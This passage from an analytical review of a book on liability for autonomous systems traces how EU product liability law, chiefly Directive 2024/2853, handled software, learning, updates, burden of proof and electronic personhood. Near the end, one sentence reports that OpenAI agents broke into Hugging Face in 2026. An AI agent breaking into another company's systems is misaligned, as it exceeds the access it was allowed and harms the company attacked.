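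Recourse transfers the task of proving a defect to an insurer, which can afford experts and may have data on thousands of similar accidents. If courts judge an algorithm by the record of the whole fleet, the insurer has a considerable advantage over a single victim. Recourse is also less wasteful than Wagner's general objection suggests, since an insurer, unlike a mower owner with one claim, can settle a whole group of claims with a manufacturer at once.

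### Insurance, compensation funds and layers of liability

Liability is of little use to a victim if the liable person has no money. Georg Borges therefore considers compulsory insurance for both operators and manufacturers. He treats it as part of a wider system, because liability insurance only pays if somebody is liable. In a later chapter, *Liability for Autonomous Systems*, he proposes strict liability for operators, and for a producer only if the producer, instead of the operator, has the central role in controlling the risk. For the self-driving car, the liable party would probably be the manufacturer. The mower is harder to classify, and a victim might need to know how its parts interact before knowing whom to sue.

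Compulsory insurance also has practical limits. Zech points out that insuring every owner of an IT system may be difficult because there will be so many systems. He also fears that liability will fall on the nearest identifiable machine. If a distant supplier sent the mower a faulty map of the garden, the owner's insurer would pay and premiums would rise, but the supplier would have no reason to improve its maps. Insurers must also be willing to offer cover at a reasonable price. Faure (2022) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Compulsory Insurance* that the European Parliament wanted the Commission to work with insurers on this when it proposed compulsory cover for operators of high-risk AI.

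Borges distinguishes funds that fill gaps in insurance from funds that would replace liability altogether. Gap-filling funds already exist for road traffic, where EU law requires each member state to have a body that compensates people injured by uninsured or unidentified vehicles. A similar fund could pay the neighbour if he never discovered whose mower had injured him.

A fund that replaces liability is a much larger change. Victims would only have to show that the harm came from a type of machine the fund covers. Makers and operators of such machines would pay into the fund and no longer be liable themselves. Hans-Peter Schwintowski defends this approach in a presentation for the European Law Institute. In his example, a company blames a decision on software in the cloud, and he thinks nobody will ever find out who caused the mistake. Health insurers pay for treatment without asking who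 caused an illness, so he asks why victims of robots and self-learning AI should be treated differently. He says New Zealand, Canada, Australia and Sweden already use such a model for road accidents.

The comparison works well for compensation but poorly for prevention, because most illnesses are not caused by a company that could have redesigned its product. Machines can record what they do, so it also seems too pessimistic to assume that nobody will ever find the cause. Borges examines the disadvantages of replacing liability with a fund but also sees potential for funds during the transition to autonomous systems. Zech, who cites this part of the chapter, would consider a fund or accident insurance where networks make individual causation impossible to prove. To keep an incentive for safety, the fund could seek recourse from those at fault and charge higher contributions to those whose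 machines cause more harm. Setting these contributions requires only statistics about groups of machines, so they are useful even when no one can explain a particular accident.

Giovanni Comandé also combines several instruments. He thinks the debate on autonomous vehicles is an insufficient model for AI as a whole and proposes "accountable multilevel liability", based on "blending liability and accountability for selecting AI liability regimes". Accountability generally means that those who handle a risk must be able to show how they managed it. In the mower case, one could imagine a strict rule for a software company that kept no record of its updates and a more lenient one for a company that tested and documented them. This would encourage companies to keep good records. But a victim might be unable to tell which rule applied without seeing the company's files, so the company would probably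 have to prove its compliance.

### Could the machine itself be liable?

In 2017 Parliament asked the Commission to examine the idea of an electronic person, under which the neighbour would sue the mower itself. Wagner analyses the idea in most detail, and Karner and Koch also discuss it in their chapters.

Wagner sees legal personality as a tool that lawmakers can give to anything they find useful to treat as a separate entity. A limited company has no mind, but it can own property, make contracts and owe compensation. He therefore rejects the philosophical debate about whether machines are intelligent or autonomous enough to be persons, since intelligence is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal personality.

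How much the status helps a victim depends on whether the robot can pay. A company usually has some assets, but a robot has none unless someone provides them. If the neighbour won his case against the mower, he might recover little more than the mower's second-hand value.

Wagner argues that an electronic person would protect manufacturers and users as a company protects its shareholders, who normally lose only what they have invested if it cannot pay. Victims would bear any losses the electronic person could not cover, and the manufacturer would have less reason to prevent accidents. Parliament's resolution had mentioned limited liability for those who contributed to a fund or jointly took out insurance.

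Making the robot liable would not make it more careful either. The threat of paying compensation influences people because they want to keep their money, and it influences companies through their owners and managers. Software does not respond to such a threat. A programmer could design it to avoid accident costs, but the programmer would then need an incentive to do so.

The law could require whoever puts a robot into service to give it capital, as some company laws require for companies. Wagner considers compulsory insurance more efficient, but it covers victims' losses only up to the limit of the policy. If a warehouse robot is an electronic person with EUR 1 million of cover and causes a fire that does EUR 3 million of harm, the insurer pays EUR 1 million and the victims lose the other EUR 2 million, even if the manufacturer could afford to pay it.

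The limit also affects safety. Suppose a redesign costing EUR 1.5 million would have prevented the fire. A manufacturer liable for all the harm would save EUR 3 million in damages, so it would choose the safer design. If the electronic person shields it from liability, it can expect to save at most EUR 1 million through lower insurance costs, so it would keep the dangerous design. Raising the cover to EUR 3 million would solve the problem for this fire, but lawmakers could require the same insurance from the manufacturer or operator without making the robot a person.

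Wagner accepts that there may be reasons to limit what manufacturers and users pay. He wants lawmakers to discuss such a cap openly instead of hiding it in the idea of an electronic person. German traffic law already caps the vehicle keeper's strict liability, but a seriously injured victim can still claim more from anyone who was at fault. If an electronic person replaced all other liability, the victim would lose that additional claim.

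He grants the idea one benefit, for unbundled products such as the mower. He thinks it would be unacceptable to make the victim work out which component caused the accident. If the mower were an electronic person, the neighbour could claim from it alone. Its insurer would pay the neighbour the €60,000 and then try to recover it from the manufacturer, the software company or the owner. The insurer would bear the cost of investigating and the risk of not recovering the money.

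Wagner does not find this sufficient for now, because he expects most robots to be closed products until unbundling becomes common. He thinks lawmakers should concentrate on product liability first. Channelling liability, or making operators strictly liable with compulsory insurance, would also provide a single defendant without creating a new kind of legal person. Every version needs a rule about who must buy the insurance, which is not obvious if a user has assembled the robot from parts.

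### Teubner's alternative

Wagner's criticism is strongest against an electronic person that pays instead of the humans behind it. In *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?* (2018), the German legal theorist Gunther Teubner proposed something more limited. He would give software agents partial legal capacity, so that the law could treat decisions as the agents' own for particular purposes without giving them assets or general rights. If an agent made a wrongful decision, the person or company using it would pay, much as an employer pays for an employee's wrongs. The agent would not shield anyone from liability, so the problem of the EUR 1 million limit would not arise.

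The law may then not need to recognise the machine at all, because lawmakers could apply the rules on employees by analogy. Karner also considers machines as "auxiliaries" in his chapter. The German rule would not help much, because an employer there can avoid liability by showing that he chose and supervised the employee carefully. A strict version would have to remove this defence.

Teubner's best reply is that ordinary rules leave a gap when a machine decides badly but no human was careless. Strict liability could fill this gap, but it usually covers physical dangers such as moving vehicles. It would be too broad for a program that gives advice or reads scans, since patients often get worse even after a good diagnosis. Under Teubner's approach, the hospital would pay only if the program's decision was wrongful. Because the decision is treated as the program's own, a court can decide whether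 it was wrongful without first finding a careless doctor or programmer.

This is a serious advantage over both strict liability and the electronic person that Wagner attacks. But the court needs a standard for when an algorithm's decision is wrongful, and setting one raises many of the same difficulties as deciding whether a product is defective. The mower would probably fail any reasonable standard if it ran into a person's foot, but the program's failure to spot a tumour on a scan would be as hard to judge as it is under the defect test.

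## How much of the book's advice became EU law?

In November 2019, the year the book appeared, the Commission's Expert Group published its report on liability for AI and other emerging technologies. The group rejected the idea of making AI systems "electronic persons" because it thought people and companies could and should be liable for any harm. It recommended strict liability for operators of technologies that work in public places and can typically cause significant harm, with compulsory insurance where the risk to outsiders justified it.

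The group defined operators by their control over the risk. A company that runs driverless taxis is a "frontend operator", while a company that continuously supplies and updates the driving system remotely is a "backend operator". Whichever had more control would be strictly liable. Manufacturers would also pay for defects that appeared after the sale, as long as they controlled the updates. They could not defend themselves by arguing that nobody could have discovered the defect.

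### Parliament's draft and the Commission's proposals

On 20 October 2020 the European Parliament voted by 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, to send the Commission a draft regulation on the liability of AI operators. Operators of high-risk AI would be strictly liable and would have to buy insurance. The draft capped their liability at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property. Operators of other AI would be liable only if they were at fault, but they would have to prove that they had been careful. Parliament had by then dropped the idea of treating AI as an "electronic person" and stated that AI systems have no legal personality.

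Wagner criticised the draft in a 2021 article for concentrating on operators, although control over autonomous systems was moving to manufacturers. The draft's coverage of backend operators seems to meet this criticism only in part. The company that keeps updating a system is often its manufacturer, but the draft excluded backend operators whose liability the 1985 Directive already covered. Many manufacturers would therefore have stayed under the old rules, including the requirement of a defect.

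The Commission did not adopt Parliament's approach. On 28 September 2022 it proposed one directive to replace the 1985 Directive and another, the AI Liability Directive, to help victims who sue under national fault-based rules. It left the questions of strict liability for operators and compulsory insurance to a later review.

### Software, learning and updates

Parliament and the national governments agreed on the first proposal, which became *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), or the 2024 Directive. It passed astonishingly quickly and quietly, as Wagner noted in *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), his expert opinion for the German parliament.

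Article 4 of the Directive lists software as a product. According to recital 13 (one of the numbered reasons that precede the articles and guide their interpretation), this applies whether the customer stores the program on a device, reaches it through the cloud or pays for a subscription. Providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product it sells, the company is liable for it instead of the volunteers who developed it.

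Information is not a product either. In the *Krone* case of 2021, the Court of Justice held that the 1985 Directive did not cover a newspaper's wrong health tip. Wagner thinks the same will apply to a chatbot that gives grossly wrong medical advice, even if the user falls ill. He approves, because he thinks the concept of a defect is unsuited to balancing freedom of information against other fundamental rights. But a chatbot is software, and a court could look for a defect in its design, such as a missing safeguard, instead of in the content of one answer. Which approach courts take matters greatly for cases like the American lawsuit over ChatGPT and a son's suicide.

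A digital service now counts as a component of a product if the product could not perform one of its functions without it. Live traffic data in a navigation system is one such "related service". A wrong weather forecast may therefore make the smart irrigation pump in the editors' example defective, if the forecast comes from the manufacturer or a supplier it has authorised. An internet connection is not a related service, but a pump that becomes dangerous whenever it goes offline could still be defective.

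Article 7 requires courts to consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. Recital 32 adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". Read literally, this would make the manufacturer pay for any harm a learning system causes, whether or not the system was defective. But a recital cannot create a rule that the articles do not contain, so Borghetti's difficulty with defining a defect in an algorithm remains.

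The 2024 Directive extends the assessment of a product beyond the time it goes into circulation to the time it leaves the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates. It can no longer escape liability by showing that a defect arose after the sale if the cause was software, a faulty update or a missing safety update within its control. The Directive does not oblige anyone to issue updates, but a manufacturer that fails to do so may have to pay for the resulting harm. This does not apply when an owner fails to install an available update, because that is beyond the manufacturer's control.

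Learning can even change a product enough that the law treats it as new. Unless product safety law sets another threshold, this happens if the change alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and changes or increases the danger. The ten-year period for claims then starts again.

These rules help the neighbour whose land the pump flooded. The manufacturer cannot defend itself merely by showing that the software learned its bad watering pattern months after the sale. But the neighbour gets nothing for crops he grew for sale, because Article 6 excludes property used only for professional purposes. Wagner calls this kind of result absurd. The owner of a private car can rely on the Directive after a crash, but the owner of a delivery van cannot.

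### Disclosure and presumptions

Victims must still prove the damage, the defect and the causal link. Lawmakers made the burden of proof considerably lighter, but they did not adopt one of Wagner's two fallbacks, which was to reverse it.

Under Article 9, a claimant who has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can obtain relevant evidence from the defendant. The request must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in a way that is easy to understand, and the defendant may have to compile new documents from its data. In the invented crash between a Boreal car and a lorry, the victims could now ask the court to make Boreal compile accident figures for its whole fleet. But they would have to sue first, because Article 9 creates no right to evidence before a lawsuit. It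 also doesn't cover evidence held by third parties.

Article 10 requires the court to presume a defect in three situations:

- the defendant does not disclose the evidence it has to disclose;
- the product breaches a mandatory safety rule that is meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

The presumption for safety breaches resembles Amato's proposal, but she relied on harmonised standards, which are voluntary. The presumption also gives some force to the Expert Group's idea of logging by design, because it applies to products that lack a recording function required by law. For AI, its value will depend partly on the AI Act, the EU's main safety law for AI systems. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers have delayed a core part of that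 Act. Wagner also points out a contradiction, which he expects the Court of Justice to resolve. Under Article 7 a product that lacks the safety required by law *is* defective, whereas under Article 10 the court only presumes that it is.

The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. A car that drives into a lorry in daylight looks like another. But the defendant can rebut every presumption, so Boreal could reply that its fleet is much safer than human drivers and that no better design was available at a reasonable cost. The court would again have to choose between judging the crash and judging the fleet, though this time Boreal would have to persuade it.

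If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as a possible reason for such difficulty, and the claimant does not have to explain how the system works. This could change the result for the neighbour with the injured foot. The expert estimated a 40% chance that the mower's software was the cause and a 35% chance that the sensor was, so neither was the probable cause. But under Article 8 the mower's manufacturer is also liable for defective components that other companies supply with its consent. If a failure of either part would count as a defect, the chance that the mower was defective is 75%.

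The neighbour would then have a good claim against one company without knowing which part failed. This would provide much of the benefit Wagner saw in electronic persons for unbundled products. The neighbour would lose this benefit if the owner chose software that the manufacturer had merely not prohibited, because failing to prohibit software does not count as consenting to it.

### Defects that nobody could discover

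Article 11 keeps the defence for undiscoverable defects, against the Expert Group's advice. The manufacturer must prove that no one could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced accessible knowledge. The relevant period now includes the time when the manufacturer still controls the product, so a company that keeps updating its software cannot rely only on what experts knew at the time of sale.

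Article 18 lets member states keep existing rules that exclude this defence, or introduce new ones for specific categories of products if the new rules are proportionate and serve the public interest. A state could perhaps exclude the defence for self-learning medical software. Wagner advised Germany to keep the defence and not to add new exceptions. He wrote that no manufacturer was known to have used it successfully under German law in 40 years.

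That record suggests that the defence does little harm, but also that manufacturers would lose little without it. It is weak evidence about systems that designers expect to behave in unforeseen ways. Boreal might argue that nobody could have foreseen this particular failure to recognise a lorry, and the victims might reply that everyone knew the system would sometimes fail to recognise things. The Directive does not specify how precise the knowledge has to be.

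### Germany, Austria and the start date

The original text of Directive (EU) 2024/2853 mistakenly left a one-day gap. It applied to products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", while the 1985 Directive continued to apply to those placed on the market before that date, so neither covered products placed on the market on 9 December itself. The European Union's *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853 des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (2026), a correction published on 7 May, changed the wording to "after 8 December". Courts will continue to apply the 1985 Directive to older products, possibly for many years.

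Member states have until 9 December to adopt the necessary national laws. The German government sent parliament its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), in February. The Bundestag scheduled the vote for 8 October (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). It passed the law that week, according to the governing coalition's announcement, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The law applies from 9 December and is the first comprehensive revision of German product liability law since 1989 (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026).

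Austria is late in implementing the Directive. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that consultation on the draft law ended on 12 November and that the government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December. A directive does not by itself give a victim rights against a private company, so Januschewsky goes too far in writing that software will count as a product throughout the EU from 9 December. Until Austria legislates, victims there will depend on the existing statute, which the courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can. A victim who loses out because of the delay may have a claim against the state.

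### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive never became law. It would have given victims access to evidence about high-risk AI and allowed courts to presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal and did so later that year, which Wagner thinks was right.

The European Parliament's centrist parties split over reviving the withdrawn AI liability proposal during a debate on global AI rules on 22 October 2026. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed "a big reluctance" among national governments and saw no prospect of an early agreement. Síkela added that the AI Act and the new product liability rules already covered some aspects of liability.

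Socialists and Greens consider the withdrawal a mistake. Brando Benifei, a Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, had argued against it on legal grounds a few days earlier, in an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). As Soares summarises his argument, fines under the AI Act can punish a company without compensating its victims, who still struggle to prove fault and causation when a system makes its own decisions. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak argued that AI companies should meet the same standards as other manufacturers. She said that if a phone charger explodes, its maker is liable and nobody calls it innovative.

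Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who helped lead the work on amending the AI Act, accused them of living on a "different planet". She objected to more regulation while European developers were falling behind American and Chinese competitors, and according to Stanciuc, she sees the AI Act as already a full rulebook. Axel Voss, a German conservative who had led Parliament's work on the 2020 draft, proposed an international inspection regime that included liability requirements, so the division is not purely between parties.

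The 2024 Directive already treats the maker of defective AI like the maker of a charger, which weakens Van Sparrentak's comparison. Her case is stronger for harm the Directive does not cover, such as discrimination, invasions of privacy and purely financial loss. But the withdrawn proposal would have helped only victims who had a claim based on fault, so bringing it back would not hold AI companies to the standard for chargers. Kokalari's answer is also incomplete because, as Benifei had said, safety rules do not compensate anyone.

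Van Sparrentak also wants liability rules to cover testing and development. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested something similar after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. The Directive covers only products that a company has placed on the market or put into service, and it compensates only natural persons, so Hugging Face could not claim compensation under it for any damage the agents caused.

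### Did the book influence the law?

The table sets the book's main proposals beside EU law as it will stand on 9 December 2026.

| Proposal | Position in the book | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Software as a product | Wagner argues for it and Koch discusses it | Adopted, including AI and cloud software |
| Easier proof | Wagner suggests reversing the burden and Amato a presumption based on standards | Partly adopted, through disclosure and presumptions that defendants can rebut |
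| Liability without defect | Wagner's other fallback | Not adopted |
| Strict operator liability | The editors lean towards it, while Wagner opposes extending it for now | No general EU rule; national law continues |
| Compulsory insurance | Borges considers it for operators and manufacturers | No new EU duty for AI; motor insurance continues |
| Electronic persons | Wagner rejects them for now | Not adopted |

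The outcome is closer to Wagner's advice than to the editors'. Lawmakers reformed product liability and left operators to national law. Article 5 also lets an insurer that has taken over a victim's rights bring the claim, which supports the recourse he wanted for motor insurers. But lawmakers may not have followed his reasoning. National governments resisted even the modest AI Liability Directive, so they would probably have resisted strict operator liability too, regardless of the economic arguments.

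Some of the same people worked on both the book and the reform. Koch, Karner and Borges belonged to the Expert Group branch that wrote the 2019 report. Staudenmayer worked in the Commission department that was later responsible for the failed proposal for an AI Liability Directive. Similarities between the book and the report may therefore show only that the same people expressed the same views twice. Staudenmayer could also have brought ideas from Brussels to Münster.

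Agreement about software is no better as evidence. Many lawyers outside the book held the same view.

The book's absence from the footnotes of the 2024 Directive is weak evidence against its influence, because those footnotes refer only to legal texts and the legislative procedure, as is normal for legislation. Wagner's opinion for the German parliament cites *Smart Products* (2022), a later volume by the same editors, but he was citing his own chapter, and the EU had already settled the main rules. He told the committee that it was too late to object to these, because Germany had to implement the Directive and was not entitled to correct it.

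Academics continued the discussion. The *European Review of Private Law* reviewed the book in 2020. When the editors published *Liability for AI* in 2023, the Commission's two proposals were under consideration, and the debate had moved from whether the EU should act to what its rules should contain.

The Directive emphasizes the manufacturer's continuing control, which is also central to Wagner's chapter. This is where the book is most likely to have influenced the Directive directly, but the Expert Group's 2019 report is a more likely source. The report made liability for later defects depend on control over updates, and the Commission had set up the group to advise it on this subject.
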